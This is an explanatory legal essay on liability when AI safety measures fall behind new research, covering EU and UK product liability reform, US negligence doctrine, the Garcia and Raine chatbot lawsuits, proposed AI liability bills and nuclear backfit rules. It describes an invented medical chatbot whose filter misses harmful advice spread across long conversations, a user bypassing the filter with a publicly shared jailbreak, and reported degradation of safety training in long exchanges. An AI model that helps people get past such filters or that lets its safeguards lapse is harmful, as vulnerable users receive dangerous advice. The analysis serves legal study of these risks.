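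Now suppose the user had pasted in a jailbreak that people had been sharing online since 2026, and had been hurt by the advice it produced. The developer could not use the development risks defence under either directive, because the weakness was known before release. Proving that no filter could stop every jailbreak would not help, because a discoverable defect falls outside the defence even if nobody could fix it.

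The developer could still argue that the chatbot wasn't defective, because the public may not be entitled to expect a filter that withstands every deliberate attack. Burton refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infection, but English judges in later cases about artificial hips have been more willing to consider such questions. The developer could also ask the court to reduce the user's compensation because she deliberately got around the filter. If somebody else had used the jailbreak to harm her, the 2024 directive would not allow a reduction for that person's conduct.

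The table assumes that a court accepts the hosted chatbot as a product, finds it defective, and decides that the long-conversation failure could not have been discovered before May.

| Cause and date of injury | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Undescribed failure, injury in March 2027 | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds if knowledge counts only up to the injury |
| Undescribed failure, injury in September 2027 | Defence succeeds, because the paper appeared after release | Defence probably fails, because the paper appeared while the developer had control |
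| Jailbreak known before release | Defence fails | Defence fails |

The May paper changes the result in only one of these situations, and only because it revealed the failure. If it had only described a cheaper or more accurate filter, it would have done little to defeat the defence.

### What compliance proves

A developer that followed every rule can still be liable. Under the 2024 directive, legal requirements excuse a manufacturer only if complying with them caused the defect. If a regulation had required the developer to check each message separately and forbidden it to keep the rest of the conversation, the developer might have this defence. A regulation that merely allowed single-message filters would not provide it.

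If a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer then has to rebut that presumption, which it can try to do by showing that the chatbot was safe despite the breach.

Breaking the voluntary EU Code does not by itself trigger this presumption. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties are mandatory, but they are a poor basis for a presumption about one person's medicines. A rule for medical software would fit her claim better, if one applied to the chatbot.

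Following the Code is useful evidence that the developer took safety seriously, but it does not establish the development risks defence. A signatory could have carried out every review on time and still missed accessible research. Its records could even help the user. If the developer updated a report in June because of the May paper, it would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness by September. This might tempt a developer to write vague reports, but they would also make it harder to prove what was undiscoverable in January.

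When a chatbot developer builds a filter bought from another company into its product, both companies can be liable if the filter is defective. The filter's maker could face a particularly demanding standard, because courts applying the directive must consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive's preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product.

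### Where countries can remove the defence

Member states have to put the 2024 directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, users generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Until that country acts, its law might not cover a hosted chatbot, because it would still use the old definition of a product.

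EU countries must mostly adopt the same product liability rules, but they can limit or exclude the development risks defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body. Article 18 of the 2024 directive lets countries keep such measures if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

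A country can also remove the defence later for a particular category of products, such as medical chatbots, if it shows that this serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. It must wait six months after notifying the Commission, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. A government could not use this procedure to abolish the defence for every product, and a rule for all AI systems might also be too broad, since AI can be part of products as different as toys and surgical robots.

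If a country removed the defence for medical chatbots, the developer could no longer defeat the March user's claim by pointing to what was known in March. She would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that its advice caused her injury.

### The law in Britain

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old directive. Because of Brexit, the 2024 directive does not apply there, but Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) reports that Northern Ireland must implement it by the same December deadline as EU countries. The user might therefore have a claim in Belfast but not in London.

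Under the 1987 Act, a product means goods or electricity. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, considers this definition too narrow for the digital economy, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). According to an earlier Legal 500 summary, software can count as a product when it is built into a physical one, but services do not count. A chatbot might be covered inside a talking medicine dispenser but probably not on a website.

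The website user would probably have to sue for negligence. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, treated harm from AI as a matter for ordinary legal principles, including negligence. Under those principles, the filter's release date doesn't decide the case. On Denning's reasoning in *Roe*, a developer that had read the May paper and left its filter unchanged could be negligent.

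Negligence also allows the developer reasonable time to respond. The developer could defend a delay of a few weeks by showing that it needed to test the new filter, especially if a hasty replacement might have let through messages that the old one caught. But the development risks defence in the 2024 directive is unavailable once the defect is discoverable, even if a careful company would still have been working on the fix. A user injured the day after the May paper appeared might therefore win under the directive but lose in negligence.

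The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on proposals that would reduce this difference. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the provisional proposals would treat software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them. They would keep the existing defences, which Mondaq confirms include the development risks defence, but adapt them for digital products. They would also restart the ten-year limit on claims after a producer substantially modifies a product.

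The Law Commission is considering hosted AI services in its consultation and asks whether their developers should count as producers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026). It also asks whether AI models should be products in their own right, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The answer could matter if one company trained the model and another built the chatbot and its filter.

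The hardest part of the reform is deciding which date's knowledge should count. Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026) reports that the Law Commission's terms of reference include whether the defence should change because companies can update some products over time. A promise to keep the defence, with updates for digital products, does not by itself settle the date. The user injured in September could rely on the May paper if the law counted knowledge up to the injury, but not if it kept the date of first supply. A clear rule on the date would help developers and injured people more than another general reference to the state of the art.

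In cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, the proposals would require the company either to accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or to try to rebut a presumption that its product was defective, according to Mondaq. If the user's full compensation would be £80,000, accepting the defect would cost the developer £40,000, ignoring legal costs and any adjustment. On the same assumptions, contesting it would cost less on average only if the developer had a better than even chance of rebutting the presumption. Good test records could raise that chance, so developers that keep them would benefit.

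None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its recommendations late that year. The government can then reject or change them. It has also promised a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that this second consultation will build on the Law Commission's review. It could eventually help companies harmed by insecure software, which the 2024 directive does not do.

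### Whether to keep the defence for AI

The case for keeping the defence is largely that it protects innovation. Marks & Clerk describes the defences in the 1987 Act as a way to avoid discouraging innovation and productivity. A developer that had to pay for dangers it could not estimate might hold back a medical chatbot or restrict it to answers too cautious to help anyone. Small companies would be especially vulnerable, because one unexpected defect could bankrupt them.

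Izquierdo Grau reports that most organisations that answered the European Commission's consultation before the new directive opposed removing the defence. That is weak evidence that the defence benefits the public. He argues that lawmakers should abolish it for products with AI, or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. AI systems can behave unpredictably, act with growing independence and have unknown vulnerabilities. If developers could use each surprise as a defence, injured people would often have no claim.

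A good reply to the argument from unpredictability is that a developer may know its model will sometimes behave in unexpected ways but have no way to discover a particular behaviour in advance. If courts treated general unpredictability as a known defect, they would in practice abolish the defence for AI, although lawmakers chose to keep it. But the defence becomes less necessary as developers retain more control over their models after release, because they can then act on new research.

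If courts count knowledge up to the injury, abolishing the defence would make no difference to the September user. It would mainly affect people like the March user, who was hurt before anyone could have discovered the weakness. She bears the loss herself under the defence, but abolition would make the developer pay, even though it could not have used the missing knowledge to protect her. Abolition would also spare both sides the kind of argument about past science that the court in *Beshada* wanted to avoid. Any effect on research would be smaller than it first appears, because the objective test already denies the defence to a developer that merely avoided finding out.

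If nobody can be held liable under the EU directive, a member state may instead compensate the March user through a national scheme, preferably without using public money. AI companies could pay into a fund according to their revenue or the risks of their products, and the developer could keep its defence. The user would be paid without having to prove what anyone knew, but the fund would need its own way to decide whether the chatbot had caused her injury. It would also have to charge companies with poor safety records more, so that careful developers don't subsidise them.

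## How does American law treat an AI safety measure that has fallen behind?

The United States has no national product liability law like the European directive. If the user in the invented case lived there, she would normally sue under state law, claiming that the developer was negligent, that the chatbot was a defective product, or both. The developer would probably call its filter "state of the art", a phrase that American courts use for two different arguments.

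The developer may argue that nobody could have known about the risk, which is mainly a defense against a claim that it should have warned its users. Or it may argue that nobody could have built a safer product at an acceptable cost, which is mainly a defense against a claim about the design. The second argument can succeed even when the danger is well known. Carmakers, for example, knew that crashes killed people long before anyone could build a working airbag.

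By September, the developer in the invented case can no longer claim ignorance, but it can still argue that the better filter was not ready. Even if a court agreed, the developer would have to explain why it had not at least warned its users.

### When a whole industry is behind

The best-known American case on industry custom is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable, even though most tug companies did not supply radios either.

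Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a reasonable guide to how careful a company should be. But a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" (quoted in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*), and the courts have the final word on what is required. Common practice is therefore only evidence of reasonable care. A developer that does less than its competitors will struggle to explain why, and even one that matches them still has to show that this was enough.

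Citing *Hooper* would not be enough for the user to win, because Hand was writing about available devices. A tug owner could buy a reliable radio cheaply, some tugs already carried one, and Hand noted no settled custom either way. The whole-conversation filter exists only as a university prototype. If a supplier had been selling it by August, the comparison would be much closer.

Her argument from *Hooper* is stronger for the test than for the filter, because the developer could have tested its chatbot with long conversations instead of single messages without inventing anything. Even if every competitor also used single messages, a court could find that the whole industry had tested carelessly.

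### Design, warnings and the duty to warn after sale

Many states base their product liability rules on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement becomes binding in a state only when that state's courts or legislature adopt it.

Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the seller's omission of it made the product not reasonably safe. A product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced such a risk and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe. Both rules apply as of the time of sale or distribution, so they resemble a time-of-adoption standard.

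A separate rule covers what the seller learns later. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
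- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A company that sold machines through dealers thirty years ago may not meet the second and third conditions, because it doesn't know who owns the machines now. But a chatbot developer can show every user a notice the same afternoon. If the May paper is convincing, all four conditions are probably met within weeks, and the developer faces a continuing standard for its warnings.

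The Restatement's duty to recall the product itself is narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. On a strict reading, the developer could keep the old filter as long as it added a warning. That makes sense for machinery, where a recall costs far more than a letter. For a hosted chatbot, replacing the filter may be almost as easy as posting a notice, and it also protects people who never read notices. The user could argue that the developer distributes the chatbot afresh every day, so its design in September must be judged by what was known in September. Courts have not settled this.

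It is also uncertain whether the Restatement covers a chatbot. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes its definition of a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". The Restatement also covers other items if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way, but it excludes services. A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product, because it concerns the developer's conduct, including the daily decision to leave the filter in place.

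The answer can also depend on the state. In California, an injured person can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing an alternative design. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's supreme court has also declined to require the alternative design described in the Restatement. Iowa has adopted the rule on warnings after sale, while Illinois courts have generally refused to require warnings about hazards that a manufacturer discovers only after the sale.

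### How much research must a developer follow?

Lawyers disagree about how quickly new research should count against an AI developer. The law professor Choi (2024) takes a fairly lenient view in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He thinks a reasonable developer has to know the techniques in common use, but he would not expect it to incorporate cutting-edge research, especially research that is "not well established in practice". Like Hand, he does not think that following industry standards is always enough.

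Choi also suggests that courts might treat AI developers like doctors and lawyers, whom they usually judge by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows one recognised school of thought is not negligent just because other doctors strongly disagree. This standard could suit AI, where methods change quickly and experts have not agreed on the best ones. Courts could still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

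The comparison with medicine is weakest for frontier models. Thousands of independent doctors shape medical custom, but frontier AI's customs are set by a handful of competing companies, each of which saves money if those customs stay undemanding. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that irresponsible practices at one company could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful.

A stricter view holds developers to an expert's knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. It argues that courts should base reasonable care in AI on "domain knowledge of potential risk", and cites *Hooper* as a case in which reasonable practice overrode custom. It also takes from cybersecurity the idea that a developer should keep monitoring its product and fix its flaws. Combined with *Borel*, which held asbestos manufacturers to an expert's knowledge,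 this approach would make the May paper count almost as soon as it appeared.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Choi is writing about what developers must build into their systems and *Borel* is about what manufacturers must know. A court could expect the developer to read the paper, check whether its own filter had the same weakness and warn users, without expecting it to install a prototype. This seems right for most new research, because developers would have to take the easy steps quickly but would have time to test a new technique before they had to adopt it.

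They still conflict over weak evidence. A single unreplicated paper is not "established in practice", but an expert would know about it. The developer's resources should matter here. Choi accepts that courts can consider the knowledge and skills of a class of people, so a court could compare a frontier developer with other frontier developers, whose researchers could repeat the May experiment in a few days. A two-person company that built the same chatbot on somebody else's model might reasonably wait for others to check the result.

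Choi also points out that in negligence, a company does not have to foresee exactly how an injury will happen if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm. This weakens the developer's defence for the months before May. In January the developer knew that its chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, which is why it had a filter, so it can't defend itself by arguing that nobody predicted the advice would come in pieces. The user still has to show that the developer left out some reasonable precaution, such as a broader test.

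*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to leaving such questions to judges because those without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while norms are still forming. This is a good reason to be cautious about finding a developer negligent for ignoring one contested paper, but a weaker reason to excuse a developer that ran no tests, since a judge can recognize that failure without understanding neural networks.

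### Strict liability for catastrophes

Some lawyers would avoid the argument about knowledge when the harm is severe enough. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches at Duke Law School, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. Even a careful blasting crew can't guarantee where the debris will land, so the law makes it pay for the damage however careful it was, a rule called strict liability. Writing after the break-in at Hugging Face, Porcaro argues that AI creates risks to computer systems that developers can't fully remove, and that strict liability would spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research.

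In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that would write this rule into state law. Developers of frontier models would be liable for any of four catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither careful work nor compliance with industry practice would be a defence.

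One user's hospitalization falls far below these thresholds. But the model bill counts all deaths and injuries from a developer's models over twelve months, so failures of a widely used medical filter could add up to 500 serious injuries without any single disaster. The developer would then be strictly liable, even to people hurt in March, before anyone had described the weakness.

Under the bill, what could be known about a risk matters again when a developer lets people download a model. The developer is then liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that occur within five years of release. The bill does not specify whether a catastrophe must be foreseeable at release or at the time of the harm, so a new kind of attack discovered in the fourth year could lead to the familiar dispute over which date applies.

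The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in support this point, because outsiders could not see them. Under strict liability, victims would not need to rely on those warnings, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

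Choi doubts that strict liability would make AI much safer. Strict liability encourages a company to use its superior knowledge of how to prevent harm, but a developer without that knowledge can only pay the penalty or stop. Supporters could reply that stopping is sometimes right, and Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should prefer strict liability.

The existing doctrine may not fit either. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss. Courts also tend to exclude activities in common use, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The institute responds by defining the dangerous activity as developing, training and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do.

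A developer can pay no more than it owns, whatever the liability rule. In 1957, the United States capped liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what victims can recover but not the possible damage.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These questions have arisen in two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after forming an intense emotional bond with one of the service's chatbots. According to AI Frontiers, her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and she blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and its lack of safeguards.

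Garcia alleged in her complaint that the companies knew of the danger early. Character.AI's founders had built a chatbot at Google, which she said Google had declined to release because of safety concerns. If she could have proved this, she would not have needed later research to show that the companies knew, because they would have known before Character.AI opened to the public in 2022.

When the lawsuit became public, Character.AI said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line if they typed certain phrases. It also announced changes to its models for minors, a clearer reminder that the chatbot is not a person, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

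In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the companies' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about what the companies knew. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

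In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the safeguards were defective or how Florida's state-of-the-art statute applies to an app that keeps changing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If a jury found that the risk was unknown when OpenAI released the model but that OpenAI should have acted afterward, the negligence claims could matter more than the strict liability claims.

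Much of what the family alleges concerns what OpenAI already knew. They allege that its systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm content without ending the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology that could block conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly argue that the safer design was infeasible. It could still argue that abruptly cutting off a distressed person might do harm.

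In October 2025 the family amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before Adam's death. They cited OpenAI's published instructions for how its models should behave. Earlier versions required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, while the May 2024 version required it to stay in the conversation. The family reads this as a decision to keep users engaged. OpenAI could defend it as a judgment about what helps people in crisis, and the evidence for that judgment would then be central.

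On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a statement about people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. It said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The developer itself was describing a weakness close to the one in the invented filter. OpenAI said it had learned this over time but did not say when. The statement helps the family's case considerably if OpenAI knew before April 2025. If OpenAI learned this while reviewing conversations in the summer, the statement shows that the weakness existed but not that OpenAI had ignored it.

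In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court has tested these claims either. The referrals could show that the safeguard was working, or that it kept detecting a danger and had no effective response.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The next month it updated its default model and reported that the new version remained more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, but a developer that tested only single messages would have had no such measurement.

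In early 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He also put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By a hearing in July, there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. At that hearing, the judge was still planning how to manage the litigation, which could last years.

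### Improvements made after an injury

A jury that hears about OpenAI's new controls might conclude that the old ones were defective. Federal courts try to prevent this with Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If, after an injury, a company takes a measure that would have made the injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might delay repairs to protect themselves in court. A repair is also poor evidence of earlier fault, since even a careful company improves its product as it learns more.

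One exception to the rule concerns feasibility. If the developer claims that a better filter was impossible, the user can show that the developer installed such a filter two months after her injury. The developer can keep this evidence out by conceding that the filter was feasible and arguing only that it had no reason to think the filter was needed. The developer therefore has to choose carefully which "state of the art" argument to make.

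California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that California's ban on such evidence applies to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims. The Raines could therefore ask to show the jury OpenAI's later improvements to support their strict liability claims, but the jury could not treat them as proof of negligence. In Garcia's federal case, Rule 407 would have excluded Character.AI's later changes as proof of either negligence or strict liability.

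Rule 407 protects only measures that a company takes after the injury in question. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's death but before 2026, so somebody hurt in 2026 could use them to show what OpenAI knew and could do by then. For a developer with millions of users, the same update can therefore be inadmissible in one case and important evidence in a later one.

Many courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. A court might exclude evidence of a new filter but admit an internal report explaining why the old one failed, or a public statement like OpenAI's about long conversations. Rule 407 does not bar the May paper, because the paper is not a measure the developer took. It can help prove that the old filter had the weakness in January, but not that the developer should have known about it then.

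### Which date the new laws would use

Legislators could settle the date themselves. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for the states. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, concerns independent audits; GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the final text. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from some claims.

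| Text | Which date's knowledge counts | What meeting a standard does |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | For warnings, the date the product left the developer's control | Counts as evidence but does not rule out a defect |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | The time of the conduct in question | Does not by itself defeat liability |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (model bill) | None, except that harm from downloadable models must be foreseeable | Gives no protection |
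| SB 813 (California law) | Not stated | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill, as introduced) | Not stated | Publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report protects against claims for critical harms, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

The AI LEAD Act's test for failure to warn is hard to apply to hosted models. A person must prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with "then-existing scientific and technical knowledge". A hosted chatbot never leaves the developer's control. The user could rely on the May paper if a court treated each conversation as a new distribution, but not if it treated the January release as the relevant moment. The European directive avoids this difficulty by referring to the whole period of control. The Senate text does not fill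 this gap with a duty to warn after sale.

Another part of the bill may be harsher than its sponsors intended. It makes a developer strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, even if the developer "exercised all possible care". This part doesn't say when the risk had to be known. A user could therefore argue that the developer is liable even for a danger nobody could have known about, as a New Jersey court decided for asbestos in *Beshada*. The developer would answer that only knowable risks can make a product unreasonably dangerous. The bill also defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not treat a surprising behaviour as outside its design.

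The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier, but it would not change the date used to judge what was known of the risk. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as introduced, so it has not become law.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is clearer about hosted models. A court would judge a model as the developer "designed, released, and maintained" it, by the state of the art at the time of the conduct. In the invented case, that conduct includes leaving the filter unchanged from May to September, so the bill in effect sets a continuing standard. A developer that matched the state of the art could still lose if its controls, protocols or tests fell short of the practices listed in the bill.

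Under its list of tests, courts would consider whether the developer tested the model again after increasing its capabilities, fine-tuning it or changing how it was deployed, but the list does not mention new research. The developer could therefore argue that its chatbot had not changed since January, although the user could point to a separate item on monitoring after release. She would get more help from a provision requiring developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce relevant records, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

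An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That protection would have depended on a certificate that might be out of date by the time somebody was hurt. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of any lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and audits are voluntary.

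According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a June 2026 version of the bill would have required the state to review standards at least once a year and to publish the date of each standard and its latest revision. The final law requires only regular review of the criteria for choosing auditors, to reflect technological developments and emerging best practices. It does not require the state to publish dates, which would have been useful in court. If an auditor had approved the medical filter in January under a standard based on single messages, the developer could offer that audit as evidence in 2029. The user's lawyer would then have to show that the standard was already out of date when the user was hurt.

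The Illinois bill would make the age of a safety measure matter much less. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill covers harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer that had published its protocol and transparency report would be liable for such harms only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Carelessly missing a paper would not make it liable. But it might be reckless to read the paper, understand that the filter could let through help with a biological weapon, and leave the filter in place. A developer would therefore again face less legal risk if it had not read the paper.

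## How far must an old safety measure be upgraded when new science appears?

Suppose the developer in the invented case accepts the May paper's findings. It still has to decide how much to spend on a better measure, and how soon. Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for half a century, because reactors keep running after the science behind their designs has changed. The six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, started up between 1971 and 1979. In 2002, when a government committee published new conclusions about earthquakes off that coast, the newest reactor was more than twenty years old.

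### Kalkar: protection that moves with knowledge

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium it can use as fuel. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, but the Constitutional Court upheld the wording.

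This wording is the highest of three German standards, above generally accepted practice and the "state of the art". The gas and water association DVGW calls this ranking the "three-step theory". The court saw a drawback in each of the lower two. Officials can easily check what most practitioners accept, but practitioners can be slow to accept a better method. Under the "state of the art", officials have to settle more technical disputes themselves.

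Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials also have to consider scientific knowledge that nobody has yet turned into a working technique. They must therefore refuse a licence if a precaution is necessary according to the latest science but nobody can build it yet. The court's president, Ernst Benda, quoted this consequence in a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). Under such a rule, a developer could not justify releasing a medical chatbot with a known failure in long conversations by arguing that no better filter existed.

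Because the Act refers to knowledge rather than fixed limits, its demands rise as scientists learn more, without a new vote in parliament. The court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought that rigid rules would set safety back. It also expected the authorities to "constantly adjust safety measures". Benda described a duty on the state to improve measures that no longer match current knowledge. He thought that in an extreme case citizens might bring a constitutional complaint against a legislature that failed to act. People affected by noise from Düsseldorf airport had tried this but lost in 1981.

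The court did not demand absolute safety. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be, and the authorities can license a reactor once damage is "practically excluded" according to current science and technology. Everyone has to bear the residual risk. Benda noted that the court had not directly addressed cost. He found it defensible to ignore cost when averting a clear danger and to weigh it when the harm is much less likely, but cost could not determine whether a precaution was scientifically necessary.

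This gives a definite answer for a new reactor, because the authorities can refuse the licence. The answer is less definite for a running reactor, because the duty to adjust its safety measures does not specify how much the operator must spend or how long it may take.

### The American backfit rule

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must justify most new demands on existing plants. *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation after a set stage of approval. The NRC can normally require a backfit only if the change substantially increases protection and the gain justifies the direct and indirect costs.

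The NRC must document its analysis, which considers factors such as the change in risk to the public, workers' radiation exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, and whether added complexity could make the plant less safe. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had found disagreement over what counted as a backfit. It wanted a designated official to approve new demands based on documented analysis.

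The cost test does not apply if a plant is breaking its licence, the NRC's rules or its own written commitments. It also does not apply to changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must always require. If several methods would achieve adequate protection, cost can help decide between them. The NRC can also redefine what level of protection is adequate. New science can therefore raise the minimum for every plant, as it can in Germany, but only once the NRC declares that the minimum has changed.

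This example of the cost test uses invented figures. A plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause $20 billion in harm. An upgrade costing $15 million, including lost production, would halve that chance, preventing an average of $1 million in harm a year. The upgrade is worth its cost if the plant will run for another 20 years, because it would prevent $20 million in expected harm, but not if the plant has only ten years left, because it would then prevent $10 million.

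Now suppose a new study of the ten-year plant puts the chance of an accident at 4 in 10,000. If the study is right, the upgrade prevents $40 million in expected harm, well above its $15 million cost. If experts give the study only a 50% chance of being right, the expected benefit is still $25 million. The expected benefit covers the cost as long as the study has at least about a 17% chance of being right. The NRC would still have to find that the upgrade substantially increased protection. If it decided that a plant with a 4 in 10,000 chance of an accident lacked adequate protection, it would have to require an upgrade whatever the cost.

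How the NRC classifies an upgrade can matter as much as the calculation of its costs and benefits. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered some plants to install reliable vents, which release pressure from the structure around a reactor. An NRC table lists that order under adequate protection. It lists a 2013 order for vents that would also work in a severe accident as a cost-justified improvement, supported by both numbers and qualitative arguments. For instruments in the pools that hold used fuel, the NRC relied on an "administrative exemption".

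### Nine years of warning at Fukushima

According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), a government earthquake committee concluded in July 2002, before the Fukushima nuclear accident, that an earthquake like the one that caused a great tsunami in 1896 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The committee put the chance of such an earthquake somewhere in that area at about 20% within 30 years.

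Five months earlier, engineers had published a different method, which started from the past tsunami that had most affected a site. A coast with no record of a great tsunami could therefore look fairly safe. Under the new assessment, an earthquake that could cause such a tsunami was possible even where none was on record.

In 2006, the nuclear regulator told operators to reassess their existing plants under new earthquake guidance. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had an affiliate calculate the tsunami height implied by the 2002 assessment. Around April 2008, the affiliate reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the southeast edge of the site. The main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and water near them could be about 2.6 metres deep.

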